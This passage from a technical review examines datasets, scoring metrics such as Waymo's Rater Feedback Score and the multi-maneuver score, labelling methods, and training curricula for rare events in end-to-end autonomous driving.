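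The last four datasets divide driving into separate tasks, much like the older datasets that Hawke and colleagues criticised. Testing a detector on CODA can show that it misses a pushchair, but not whether the car would have stopped for it.

WOD-E2E, nuReasoning and KITScenes LongTail have the inputs and outputs for whole driving. Together they contain about 136 hours, most of it from nuReasoning. Impromptu VLA has another 144 hours, with descriptions of driving decisions, and Huang and colleagues mark it as covering rare events, but it lacks object boxes and maps. By the estimate that rare events make up 0.03% of driving, a fleet would have to drive for about 450,000 hours to record 136 hours of them at random. If nuReasoning is typical, however, only about one in 250 of the clips shows an extremely rare event or an imminent collision.

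## Labelling and scoring rare events that have several acceptable answers

Once a team has found clips of rare events, it has to decide what counts as driving well in them. For ordinary driving, researchers mostly treat the human driver's path as the right answer. This works less well in an emergency, and WOD-E2E, KITScenes LongTail and nuReasoning have each tried to replace or supplement the driver's path.

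### Why the usual labels fail

Suppose a ladder falls off a van ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. One driver brakes hard and stops after about 19 metres. Another moves into the empty lane to the left and keeps going. Three seconds later the two cars are about 26 metres apart, and both drivers have done well. A recording contains only one of these responses, so the other would have a large displacement error.

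Scores that rely on labelled objects have other problems in rare events. Xu and colleagues at Waymo reject PDMS, the standard NAVSIM score, because it needs labels for things like a flock of birds. They add that it heavily penalises leaving the road, although a driver may have to put two wheels on the verge to avoid a crash. It also rewards comfort, which should matter very little when a car is swerving around a falling scooter.

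nuReasoning's planning score has some of the same features. Huang and colleagues define it as:

$$\mathrm{NPS} = C \times D \times (0.5\,L + 0.3\,P + 0.2\,F)$$

Here $C$ is the score for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, $D$ for staying on the drivable area, $L$ for likeness to the recorded path, $P$ for progress along the route and $F$ for comfort. Each runs from 0 to 1. A driver who swerved smoothly around the ladder when the recorded driver braked could get full marks for everything except likeness and score only 50 out of 100. If the swerve crossed onto a verge that is not marked as drivable on the map, the score could fall to zero. Huang and colleagues gave likeness the largest weight because good driving in rare events depends heavily on context, and they considered the recorded path the most informative reference available.

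### How Waymo's raters judged the alternatives

For WOD-E2E, Xu and colleagues asked people to rate several possible paths in each clip. The work had three steps.

A labeller watched the whole clip to understand the event and the decision it called for, then chose the earliest frame in which the event was visible to the cameras and wrote down a short reason for the choice. The instructions also asked for a frame in which the car had already begun to respond, for example by starting to brake. These requests conflict, because a car responds only after the event becomes visible. Xu and colleagues made the second request to avoid a bias from the car's earlier motion, presumably because several seconds of steady driving would push a model towards carrying on. But a model also receives the car's motion over the previous four seconds, so its input may contain the beginning of the right response.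 On nuScenes, models learned to rely on this kind of hint.

Choosing one moment matters because most of a rare-event clip is ordinary driving. In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark and rank whatever should influence the driver's decision, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light, in 416,119 frames of WOD-E2E. The annotators marked 395,379 items and ranked 67.9% of them first in their frame. If every frame with a marked item has exactly one item ranked first, about 65% of frames contain something that should influence the decision and 35% do not. The car keeps its lane in 84% of the frames.

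A forecasting model used the detected objects, the map and the predicted movements of other road users to produce up to 64 paths that the car could take from the chosen moment. A program grouped the paths by speed, acceleration and lane changes, then usually took the leftmost, middle and rightmost path from each group, which left fewer than 12 in most cases. A labeller picked three, including at least one good path and two that handled the situation differently and possibly worse.

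The labellers chose from paths that the forecasting model proposed instead of drawing their own, so the result depends on which paths it offered. If Waymo's perception software missed a sheet of glass on the road, the model might not have proposed a path around it.

Trained raters viewed each path together with the camera images, the map and the other road users, and could move back and forth through the clip. Each path started with 10 points and lost points for each fault.

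| Criterion | Fault | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision, near miss or other unsafe situation | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law, including rules about emergency vehicles | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking | Unnecessary, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Needless lane changes, hesitation, or overreaction to something distant | 1 |

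Raters could deduct more when a path had several faults. Xu and colleagues regard 6 as the lowest rating for a safe and feasible path, and the best path in every clip scored at least 6. Many third-ranked paths scored below 6, as intended, because the ratings should also identify bad driving.

The deductions are surprisingly small. A path with only a safety fault scores 8, the same as one with too much braking and some hesitation. Even a path with all five faults scores 2 before any extra deduction. A rater would presumably score a crash much lower than 8, but the written rule allows extra deductions only for combinations of faults. A score of 8 may therefore mean either slightly annoying or dangerous driving.

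### The Rater Feedback Score

Xu and colleagues use these ratings to compute a Rater Feedback Score (RFS) for any new plan. The score compares the plan with the three rated paths 3 and 5 seconds into the future. Each rated path has a rectangular "trust region" around it, and a plan inside the region receives that path's full rating.

The rectangle's size depends on the time and on the car's speed. At full size, the plan may be up to 1 metre to the side and 4 metres ahead or behind at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page of rules for its public challenge, explains the generous limit along the road by the difficulty of judging depth from cameras. These limits shrink at low speed, according to the rated path's initial speed $v$ in metres per second:

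$$\mathrm{scale}(v)=\begin{cases}0.5, & v<1.4\\[2pt] 0.5+0.5\times\dfrac{v-1.4}{11-1.4}, & 1.4\le v<11\\[2pt] 1, & v\ge 11\end{cases}$$

Multiplying the full-size limits by this scale gives the limits that apply to the plan. At time $t$, let $m_i(t)$ be the plan's sideways distance from path $i$ divided by the sideways limit, or its lengthways distance divided by the lengthways limit, whichever is larger. If $r_i$ is the rating of path $i$, the score from that path is:

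$$s_i(t)=r_i\times 0.1^{\max\{m_i(t)-1,\;0\}}$$

The final score takes the best of the three paths at each time, averages the two times, and raises any result below 4 to 4:

$$\mathrm{RFS}=\max\left\{4,\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t\in\{3,5\}}\max_i s_i(t)\right\}$$

For example, a path rated 10 might start at 6.2 metres per second, about 22 kilometres per hour. The scale is then $0.5+0.5\times 4.8/9.6=0.75$, so the sideways limit at 3 seconds is 0.75 metres. A plan 0.9 metres to the side at that time is 1.2 times the limit away, and its score is $10\times 0.1^{0.2}$, about 6.3. At 5 seconds the sideways limit is 1.35 metres. If the plan is then 1.2 metres to the side, it is inside the trust region and scores 10. The average of the two scores is about 8.2.

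The score drops steeply outside the region, losing nine tenths of its value by twice the limit. A plan that is at 1.4 times the limit at both 3 and 5 seconds, for a path rated 10, scores the minimum of 4. In the example, 1.4 times the limit at 3 seconds is only 30 centimetres beyond the edge of the region.

For its leaderboard, Waymo averages the scores within each of the 11 scenario types and then across the types, so a type with few clips counts as much as a common one. Ties go to the model with the lower displacement error, measured from the highest-rated path rather than the path the car drove.

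### What the minimum of 4 hides

Xu and colleagues give examples of plans that score 4. In one, all three rated paths turn left and the model turns right. In another, one rated path stays in its lane, another changes lane, and the model speeds through the unrated space between them. A sensible response that the raters never saw, such as stopping on the verge, could also score 4, and so could a plan that runs into a pedestrian. The minimum score therefore does not distinguish a plan known to be dangerous from one that is merely different from the rated paths.

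The minimum also hides how wrong the worst plans are. Bao and colleagues tested two models trained only on the original WOD-E2E data. One had an average displacement error of 28 metres over five seconds and an RFS of 5.21. The other had an error of 13 metres and an RFS of 5.24. Both models drive terribly, and the score barely separates them. The minimum does prevent a few absurd plans from ruining a model's average, as they can with displacement error.

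There is also some doubt about the scoring rule, because the paper and Waymo's challenge page describe it differently. In the paper, a plan gets the highest of its scores against the three paths, and the minimum applies to every result. On the challenge page, a plan gets the rating of the closest path, and the minimum applies only to plans outside all the trust regions.

The two rules can give very different scores. If a plan lies within the trust regions of two paths, one rated 9 and the other 3, and is slightly closer to the one rated 3, the paper's rule gives it 9 and the challenge page's rule gives it 3. The challenge page's rule would then rank it below a plan that turned the wrong way, which would score 4. Researchers who train a model to maximise the score need to know which rule the official program follows.

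### Traffic that ignores the plan

The raters saw each path alongside the recorded movements of the other road users, which stay the same for every path. A path that goes first at a four-way stop may therefore appear to hit a car that would have waited. Unlike an automatic collision check, a human rater can allow for this, but still has to guess what the other driver would have done.

Xu and colleagues checked the ratings in Waymax, a simulator in which the other road users can react. They made the simulated car follow each rated path and recorded its progress and whether it collided, left the road, drove the wrong way or left the route. The path with the best RFS was also the best by these measurements in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for the path with the lowest displacement error. A random choice among the three paths would match about a third of the time.

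This is the best evidence for the RFS, but it tests the raters more than the formula. The simulated car followed only paths that people had already rated, so the result doesn't show whether a plan 1.2 times the limit away from a good path drives a third worse. It also doesn't show what a model would do in the following seconds, when its earlier plan has changed what it sees. The measurements also count leaving the road as a fault, which Xu and colleagues criticise in PDMS, so the raters may have been right in some of the 18% of cases where they and the simulator disagreed.

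In another check, Xu and colleagues improved a simple driving model in steps that ought to help with rare events, such as training it on WOD-E2E and giving it all the cameras. Its RFS rose with each step, from 7.14 to 7.39 overall. This is reassuring but weak evidence that RFS reflects driving quality, because the check assumes that each step made the model drive better.

Xu and colleagues also compared the RFS with displacement error for 19 models on the public leaderboard and found only a weak relation. WayNet had one of the lowest displacement errors, at 2.8 metres, but a lower RFS than most. HMVLM had a higher displacement error than many others but one of the highest RFS results. Xu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the RFS is needed, but a weak relation alone shows only that the two scores measure different things. The comparison with Waymax gives a reason to prefer the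 RFS.

### The multi-maneuver score

Wagner and colleagues, who made KITScenes LongTail, score plans in a similar way but with a different set of references. Each of their clips has three reference paths, which come from five categories:

| Reference path | How they made it | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-like | The path the human driver took, smoothed | 10 |
| Wrong speed | The same path at an average speed 20% higher or lower | 7 |
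| Neglects the instruction | Drawn by hand: reasonable driving, but a left turn instead of a right, for example | 4 |
| Off the road without a crash | Drawn by hand | 1 |
| Crash | Drawn by hand: hitting the car ahead or a fixed object | 0 |

In the top three categories, a plan loses one point if it has over 44% more jerk than the reference and another if it winds over 6% more. These limits match the typical variation among the human drivers' own paths.

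A program finds the reference path most similar to the plan. The similarity $s$ is 1 inside a rectangle whose size depends on speed, much as in Waymo's score, and falls in a straight line to 0 at twice the limit. If $M$ is the score of the matched reference after any comfort deduction $c$, the multi-maneuver score is:

$$\mathrm{MMS}=\begin{cases}0, & \langle v_{\mathrm{plan}},v_{\mathrm{ref}}\rangle\le 0.5\,|v_{\mathrm{ref}}|\\ M, & M\in\{0,1\}\text{ and }s\ge 0.4\\ s\,M, & s\,M\ge 3.5-c\\ 3.5-c, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

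The program applies the first line that fits. The top line gives zero to a plan that does not follow on from the car's current motion. Here $v_{\mathrm{plan}}$ and $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the velocities at the start of the plan and of the reference. The next line covers plans that resemble a known crash or a known departure from the road. Other plans get the score of their reference, reduced according to their distance from it, and a plan that matches nothing gets 3.5 minus the comfort deduction. In one of Wagner and colleagues' examples, a plan with a similarity of 0.75 to the wrong-speed path for a left turn scores $0.75\times 7=5.25$.

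The two scores differ most in their treatment of bad plans:

| | Rater Feedback Score | Multi-maneuver score |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks for | Any path that raters find faultless | Only the path the human drove |
| Loss at 1.2 times the limit | 37% | 20% |
| Plan that matches nothing | 4 | 3.5, less any comfort deduction |
| Plan that matches a known crash | The raters' mark, or 4 if that is higher | 0 |

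Wagner and colleagues therefore score a known crash differently from an unfamiliar plan, which the RFS does not do. However, a plan that crashes in a way nobody drew still gets about 3.5, only half a point less than a safe plan that ignores the instruction.

The multi-maneuver score still treats one path as the best. If the instruction is "drive straight on" and a driver could pass a fallen branch on either side, a path on the recorded side scores up to 10, while one on the other side scores much less unless it lies close enough to the recorded path. Waymo's raters could give both paths 10. The score for leaving the road is more flexible than a penalty based on a map, because an annotator can look at the scene and decide not to draw a path that leaves the road where the verge is the best way out.

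The correlations with closed-loop driving mentioned earlier, 0.59 for this score and −0.45 for displacement error, come from SimLingo's drives in Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark where other road users react. Wagner and colleagues picked moments that resembled their own categories of rare scene, drew reference paths for them, and scored the path SimLingo then drove. They compared these scores with Bench2Drive's driving score for the whole scenario. Based on the squared correlations, the new score accounts for only about 35% of the variation in driving scores, and displacement error accounts for even less, about 20%.

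Some scenarios had a perfect driving score but a multi-maneuver score of zero. Wagner and colleagues attribute this to the rule about current motion, which has no equivalent in the driving score. They consider the zero correct, but the published formula could also give zero to a correct plan. If the plan and the reference have the same velocity, the formula's first line gives zero whenever the car is moving at half a metre per second or less, so a car waiting correctly at a red light would score zero. Their program may handle this case differently.

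Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that the score also doesn't account for how other traffic would react to the car. They chose scenes in which the car has to react to its surroundings more than other drivers have to react to it. This reduces the problem for roadworks or snow, but the problem would be larger for merging.

### Written reasons for driving decisions

A path shows what a driver did but not why. If the car slows down near a parked van, the reason might be a child beside the van or a red light beyond it, and a model that learns the wrong reason will slow down in the wrong places. Some researchers therefore attach written explanations to rare-event clips.

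Wagner and colleagues collected their explanations from self-driving researchers from Spain, China and Germany. Each expert watched a clip and answered five questions. The first asked what the expert noticed, given the driving instruction. The other four asked for reasons for the car's steering and speed, over the next three seconds and then over the two seconds after that. Experts could answer in their mother tongue or another language they spoke fluently, because Wagner and colleagues wanted their most intuitive reasoning. Experts were to speak most of their answers, which a speech-recognition program transcribed, but they could write instead if they preferred. The explanations are in English, Spanish and Chinese.

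A program generated the last four questions from the human driver's path. If the path moved slightly to the right, the question was "why are you going to steer slightly to the right?" This keeps the explanation consistent with the driving, but it gives the expert no chance to disagree with the action. It can also produce answers with little content. In one example, a car has just overtaken a lorry on a motorway, and the reason given for steering slightly right is "to perform a smooth lane change to the right lane", which restates the action. The answer about speed is more useful because it gives a reason for keeping the same speed, which is to increase the distance from the lorry.

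Huang and colleagues needed labels for many clips, so they used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the first drafts for nuReasoning. Gemini received video from several cameras, the car's motion, the map, the route, and the path the car then took. It described the scene, listed the things that mattered, named the driving decision and explained it. Because the input included the car's later path, the explanations may draw on information the driver did not have. Huang and colleagues present them as explanations of observed decisions, not as the best possible actions or as what the driver was thinking.

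For each decision, the annotations also list other actions the car could have taken, such as changing lane instead of braking, and mark each as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. This is the most direct way to record that a scene has several acceptable answers. However, nobody tried the alternatives, so the marks are judgements about what would have happened.

One expert checked each draft and another audited the result. Before any corrections, the experts agreed with Gemini on 84.69% of the decision labels and 76.11% of the labels for alternatives. The alternatives were probably harder because the recording shows only the outcome of the actual decision. The experts may have agreed more readily because they were reviewing a finished draft instead of writing their own. They corrected wrong labels and removed cases that remained ambiguous. The removals make the labels more reliable, but they probably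 also exclude some cases in which experienced drivers would disagree about what to do.

### Labels made by software

Bao and colleagues used both people and programs to label AnchorReasoning. People chose and ranked up to five things that mattered in each frame and described what each was doing. They clicked on each one, and an image model traced its outline. Other programs tagged the weather, the road type, the kind of vehicle and the colour of traffic lights. Language models then wrote the explanations, which people inspected and corrected.

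Before using the programs, Bao and colleagues compared them with human labels. They describe the results as agreement rather than accuracy because the human labels may be ambiguous.

| Automatic label | Number compared | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 7,450 frames | 100% |
| Type of vehicle | 3,720 vehicles | 98.95% |
| Direction of an object from the car | 4,439 objects | 98.42% |
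| Traffic-light colour | 11,318 lights | 97.81% |
| Visibility | 7,450 frames | 88.68% |
| Weather | 7,450 frames | 83.57% |
| Road structure | 7,450 frames | 82.32% |
| Type of area, such as suburban | 7,450 frames | 76.51% |

High overall agreement can hide failures on uncommon cases. A program that labelled traffic lights almost never confused red with green, but in one set of 5,300 lights it found only 42% of the yellow ones. With a looser definition of yellow, it found 87% of them but also labelled so many red lights yellow that only 6% of its yellow labels were right. The researchers therefore had people label yellow lights instead.

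The same problem arises with weather. Yoo and colleagues tested three models on naming the weather in 800 frames from the Seeing Through Fog dataset, with 100 frames for each combination of weather (snow, dense fog, light fog or clear) and time of day (day or night). A model only had to answer "fog" for either kind of fog. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, which Bao and colleagues used to tag weather.

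| Weather in the dataset's labels | Correct by day | Correct at night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

The other two models recognised light fog at night in 4% and 5% of frames. Qwen's overall result is 63%, well below its 84% agreement on the Waymo frames. Differences in the mix of weather probably explain much of the gap. Only 1.5% of AnchorReasoning's frames are labelled as fog, so a program that missed all of them would lose at most 1.5 percentage points. A researcher who searched such labels for foggy nights, which a rare-event dataset needs, might find very few.

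Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels, as with the 47 frames labelled clear in which Qwen reported both snowy weather and snow on the road. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model's answers and the dataset's labels may differ in whether "snow" includes snow on the ground or only falling snow. Bao and colleagues instructed the same model to count snow on the ground, and even icy patches, as snowy weather. If the 47 frames did have snow on the road, Qwen's answers would be errors in one dataset and correct in the other. Counting them as correct would raise Qwen's result on clear frames from 48% to about 72%.

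A clearer definition can settle whether a snowy road under a blue sky counts as snowy weather. It is harder to define "overly cautious" driving, which loses a point in Waymo's ratings, clearly enough to settle whether slowing to 20 kilometres per hour beside a group of cyclists qualifies.

### How much people disagree, and what labelling costs

All the agreement figures above are between a program and a person. Agreement between two people who rate the same path independently would be more useful, since no program can be expected to match people better than they match each other. Bao and colleagues had a second annotator check every choice of what mattered in a frame, and a third settle substantial disagreements by majority vote, but they don't report how often the annotators disagreed.

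Random disagreement between raters would probably have little effect on Waymo's score. If ratings varied by about a point from clip to clip, the average over 1,505 test clips would move by only about 0.03. A bias shared by all the raters would not average out. The published scores of the better models are between about 7.5 and 8, so they differ by less than the one-point deduction for needless braking. Raters who were a little too strict about caution could therefore change the order of the models.

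None of the teams gives a price for its labels, but nuReasoning provides enough detail to estimate the work. Two experts reviewed each of its roughly 57,000 moments with decision labels. At a minute per review, which is probably optimistic, that is 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Bao and colleagues saved money by running a model on their own computers for simple scenes and using GPT-5.2, a commercial model, only for complicated ones. They also reused text for consecutive frames with identical labels.

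Waymo's ratings need more human work per clip, because someone has to find the moment to rate, pick three paths and rate each on five criteria. The 1,984 validation and test clips would require nearly 6,000 rated paths. The 2,037 training clips have no ratings, so a model trained on them can only learn to copy the recorded path. Bao and colleagues found ratings for 456 frames in the validation set, covering 455 of its 479 clips, although Xu and colleagues describe the whole set as rated.

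Outside researchers can calculate the score themselves only on these few hundred clips. For the test clips, they must send their plans to Waymo, which accepts six submissions every 30 days. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboard remains open.

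## Training on rare events: which clips, how often and in what order

Once a team has found and labelled its rare clips, it has to decide how much of the training they should take up. If it uses every clip equally often, the model learns mostly from ordinary driving, but training on little except emergencies may make the model worse at following a lane. Wayve's researchers asked for data curricula in 2021, in effect asking companies to publish how they divide training between rare and ordinary clips.

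### Why ordinary driving dominates

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over the clips it receives. If rare clips make up a share $q$ of those clips, the average is:

$$L(q) = (1-q)\,L_{\mathrm{common}} + q\,L_{\mathrm{rare}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{common}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{rare}}$ are the model's average errors on ordinary and rare clips. If the program treats every clip equally, $q$ is the natural share of rare clips, about 0.03% by Waymo's estimate.

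Suppose a change to the model would halve its path error on rare clips, from 4 metres to 2, and add one millimetre to its error on ordinary clips. Most engineers would accept that. But if rare clips make up 0.03% of the clips drawn, the improvement lowers the average error by only 0.6 millimetres, while the ordinary clips raise it by about one millimetre. The average gets worse, so training will tend not to produce the change. If rare clips made up 5% of the clips drawn, the same change would cut the average by almost 10 centimetres. The gain and the loss cancel at a share of about 0.05%. A large model can often improve on rare clips without getting worse on ordinary ones, so the conflict is not always this sharp.

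Raising the share of rare clips means repeating the same ones. A million random clips would include about 300 rare ones. To make these 5% of a million draws, the program has to show each about 167 times, while an ordinary clip appears about once. The model may then memorise the 300 clips instead of learning what they have in common, so the number of different rare clips matters as well as their share.

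*HelloWorld* (2026), a paper about a model that generates driving videos, describes how a team rebalanced a large fleet's recordings. Of the raw clips, 82.8% showed a straight road. From about 1.86 million usable clips, the team kept every clip with at least one of 114 uncommon tags, such as tunnels, animals or hard braking, and thinned out the rest, leaving 493,500. The team then adjusted the share of straight roads by changing how often each kind of clip repeats in training, because that is easier to undo than deleting clips.

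### Waymo's difficulty model

Tags work only for events that someone thought to list. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (December 2022), Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues described a Waymo method that avoids this limit. They used the crashes of earlier planners to train a model that estimates how difficult a clip is.

1. Waymo routinely tested unfinished planners by letting them control the car in simulated versions of recorded clips. Reviewers labelled the runs in which the planner caused a collision or a near miss.
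2. For each recorded clip, a program drew two pictures from above. One showed the path of the recording car, and the other showed the road and the paths of other road users. A neural network converted each picture into an embedding, or numerical summary. The network learned to do this by judging whether two pictures came from the same clip.
3. A small network learned to predict from the embedding whether the simulated run had ended badly. It trained on 5,600 collisions and near misses and 80,000 uneventful runs. The researchers had discarded most of the uneventful runs, so the resulting score between 0 and 1 ranks clips by difficulty but is not the probability of a crash.
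4. The researchers scored more than five million ten-second clips, or 14,000 hours of driving, and sorted them into ten equal groups by difficulty. They then trained a new planner that drew more often from the harder groups.

The method assumes that clips in which several old planners failed will also be hard for a new one. This assumption held up, as the new planner collided more often in clips with higher difficulty scores. To keep the test fair, the researchers trained the difficulty model on recordings made at least six months before those used for the planner.

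They compared three ways of favouring hard clips, each using only a tenth of the data. The first trained only on the hardest group. The second set each group's weight by its range of scores, which gave the hardest group about 57% of the draws. The third changed during training. It started with equal weights and moved gradually towards weights proportional to each group's average score:

$$q_k(t) = (q_k^{\text{start}} - q_k^{\text{end}})\,\alpha^{t} + q_k^{\text{end}}$$

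Here $t$ is the training step, $q_k$ is the weight of group $k$ before the program scales the ten weights to add up to 1, and $\alpha = 0.999975$. With the published values, the hardest group rises from 10% of the draws at the start to about 26% after 100,000 steps and 35% when training ends at 200,000 steps. The easiest group falls from 10% to about 1%.

| Training clips | Collisions (%) | Left the route (%) | Left the road (%) | Any of these (%) | Progress compared with the recorded driver (%) |
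|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clips | 1.46 | 1.38 | 0.73 | 3.33 | 81.2 |
| Random tenth | 1.50 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 3.28 | 81.1 |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15 | 1.14 | 0.98 | 5.91 | 81.9 |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23 | 1.33 | 0.74 | 3.10 | 78.0 |
| Weighted by range of scores | 1.17 | 1.35 | 0.75 | 3.07 | 80.7 |
| Gradual schedule | 1.25 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 2.92 | 80.5 |

The table gives averages over ten training runs, tested on 20,000 randomly chosen clips. The random tenth did as well as the whole dataset, so most of the extra ordinary driving did not improve the planner. Compared with training on everything, the gradual schedule cut collisions by about 15%. Bronstein and colleagues also report 14% better route adherence, but route failures fell only from 1.38% to 1.19% of clips. Even the best planners in the table were far from ready for the road, since a collision in 1.25% of ten-second clips is about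 one every 13 minutes.

Bronstein and colleagues found that training can focus too heavily on hard clips. The planners trained on the hardest tenth, or with the steepest weights, had by far the fewest failures on the hardest test clips. On easy clips they did no better than the planner trained on a random tenth, and sometimes worse, especially at keeping to the route and staying on the road. Their training had included too little simple driving. The gradual schedule improved less on hard clips but did best overall. Bronstein and colleagues did not test a schedule that moved from hard clips to easy ones, so the result doesn't show whether the order helped or only the milder mixture.

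The hardest tenth also isn't rare by the standard of Waymo's later dataset, which is 0.03%. The researchers found by inspection that about half of the clips had no other moving road users, and that in another quarter the moving road users were not necessarily close enough to matter. Much of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding empty roads. The difficulty model also used recorded positions, so it would probably have rated a clip as easy if glare on a camera was the only difficulty.

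### Rewards where examples are scarce

Copying a human driver requires enough examples to copy. In the same month, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, also from Waymo and Google, combined copying with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions in a simulator and learns from a reward. The reward was simple:

$$R = \min(d_{\mathrm{car}} - 1,\; 0) + \mathrm{clip}(-1 - d_{\mathrm{edge}},\; -2,\; 0)$$

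Here $d_{\mathrm{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and $d_{\mathrm{edge}}$ is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. The clip function keeps the second term between −2 and 0. The car loses nothing if it stays at least a metre from other vehicles and at least a metre inside the edge. If it passes half a metre from another car, it loses half a point. The training objective also includes a term that favours acting as the human driver did. In familiar situations both the reward and this term guide the model, and in unfamiliar ones it relies mainly on the reward.

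The researchers cut over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second clips and used the difficulty model to select hard ones. Every method did best when trained on the hardest 10%. When trained on only the hardest 1%, or 40,000 clips, imitation alone did much worse, but the method combining imitation with reinforcement learning remained robust. On the most difficult test clips, the combined method had 38% fewer collisions and departures from the road than imitation alone. Reinforcement learning alone did worse than the combined method and produced swerves and abrupt acceleration.

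So a model may need fewer rare clips if it is also trained with a reward. The test had weaknesses, though. The other road users replayed their recorded movements, and the same difficulty model picked both the hard training clips and the hard test clips, so the gain may be smaller on kinds of events that the difficulty model would not recognise. Both Waymo papers also used planners that received maps and the positions of other road users, so their findings may not carry over to end-to-end models that learn from camera images.

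### More driving or different driving

Companies want to know how much better a model will get with more data, because collecting and labelling it is expensive, as *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured this on an end-to-end model with up to four million clips, or about 30,000 hours, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The average displacement error in open-loop tests followed a power law:

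$$\text{error} = 0.6833 \times (\text{number of clips})^{-0.188}$$

The error is normalised, so only its relative changes matter. Doubling the data cuts the error by about 12%, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data.

The researchers also ran closed-loop tests on 100 scenes they had reconstructed for simulation, and the gains there did not follow the power law. Scores for efficiency and route following rose steadily with more data. Safety and comfort scores improved quickly at first, but more slowly once the dataset reached 200,000 to 700,000 clips. The two tests used different scenes, so they aren't strictly comparable.

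Zheng and colleagues then kept the total at two million clips but included more from two types of scene that the model handled badly. Judging by the labels, one type involves changing lanes towards a side road, and the other involves joining a fast main road from a side road.

| Scene type | Clips of this type | Share of the training data | Displacement error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change towards a side road | 4,972 | 0.25% | 0.788 |
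| | 7,218 | 0.36% | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 1.1% | 0.529 |
| Joining a fast main road | 643 | 0.03% | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.07% | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.13% | 0.593 |

For the lane changes, about 17,000 extra clips cut the error by a third. If this type followed the power law for the whole dataset, the same cut would take more than eight times as much data of every kind, or about 15 million extra clips. This comparison is rough because the law describes the average over all types, but the difference is large enough that it would remain even if the estimate were well off. The second type started at 0.03% of the data, the same share as Waymo's rare events, and fewer than 2,000 extra clips cut its error by about a quarter.

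This is good evidence that adding targeted clips is far more efficient than adding clips of every type, at least for matching the path that a human drove. But the researchers tested only two types of event, leaving a road and joining one, and report only open-loop errors for them. Both are ordinary manoeuvres, and a type of event with many variations, such as objects falling from lorries, might need many more clips.

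Zheng and colleagues also found that a model can sometimes handle a type of scene missing from its training data. They removed two types from training, including steering around an obstacle on a fast road. With 50,000 training clips, the model did clearly worse on the missing types than on similar scenes. With two million clips, its error on the fast-road obstacles was lower than on some types it had trained on. They suggest that it had learned fast driving and slow obstacle avoidance separately and combined them. If so, the clips most worth collecting show scenes that a model can't handle by combining skills learned from ordinary clips.

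More data may also teach a model the wrong things about other road users. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained imitation planners on increasing amounts of Waymo's motion data. The improvement in simulated driving levelled off after about 20,000 nine-second scenes. To see what the planners had learned, they trained simple classifiers to read the future positions of nearby vehicles from a planner's internal signals. With more data, planners became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but just before near-collisions in simulation, the dangerous vehicle showed up in these signals too late. Correcting the mistaken prediction inside the model usually made its planned path safer, so the mistake seems to be part of the cause of the near-collisions. Ordinary scenes contain few vehicles that demand an urgent response, which may be why adding more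 scenes did not fix the problem.

### How teams choose clips now

Adding the clips a model is least certain about can improve it less than adding clips at random. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, from NVIDIA and two universities, compared ways of choosing 4,000 ten-second clips to add to the 1,000 on which a model had already been trained. The model's score, on an extended version of NAVSIM's metric, rose from 72.0 to 80.4 with random clips, but only to 73.5 with the clips about which it was least certain. Uncertain clips may be unusual without being useful, or they may all be unusual in the same way.

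Their own method, MOSAIC, splits the recordings into groups and estimates how much each group would help. It trains pilot models with extra clips from one group at a time and fits a curve to the gains:

$$\Delta U_i(n) = a_i\left(1 - e^{-n/\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of clips added from group $i$, $a_i$ is the most the group can add to the score, and $\tau_i$ sets how quickly the gains shrink. MOSAIC then adds clips one at a time, each from the group whose next clip has the largest expected gain. With cities as the groups, it started with Boston and Singapore, moved to Pittsburgh as their gains shrank, and took clips from Las Vegas last. It reached 84.3 with the 4,000 clips. In a separate test on NAVSIM's training data, it needed only 2,400 clips to match the score from all 4,141 available.

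A simpler method, which picks clips that differ as much as possible, scored 83.6 in the first test, so variety accounts for most of the gain over random choice. Neither method specifically selects rare events. MOSAIC picks clips to improve a given score, so if that score mostly measures ordinary driving, MOSAIC would probably pick clips that help with ordinary driving.

An entry to NVIDIA's 2026 challenge for end-to-end models in its AlpaSim simulator used more targeted rules. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AXE*, at the Korean university KAIST, already had about 2,000 of NVIDIA's reconstructed scenes. They added 1,400 clips from a pool of 9,924 that they had labelled automatically, using three rules:

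- **Filling gaps.** They sorted every clip by how the car sped up or slowed down, how sharply it turned, and which kinds of road user were nearby. This gave 240 combinations, and they took clips from combinations that were thin in the existing data. After the first round of training, they also looked for clips like those the model had failed on.
- **Searching descriptions.** A language model that can watch video filled in 27 facts about each remaining clip, such as whether another vehicle cut in. The researchers searched these for scenes like the model's failures and for rare events. They kept every clip of an accident or breakdown and nearly every one with an emergency vehicle, but only a few of the many with roadworks or pedestrians.
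- **Measuring distance.** Another network turned each clip into an embedding. The researchers first kept clips far from anything in the training data, then favoured those close to the failures.

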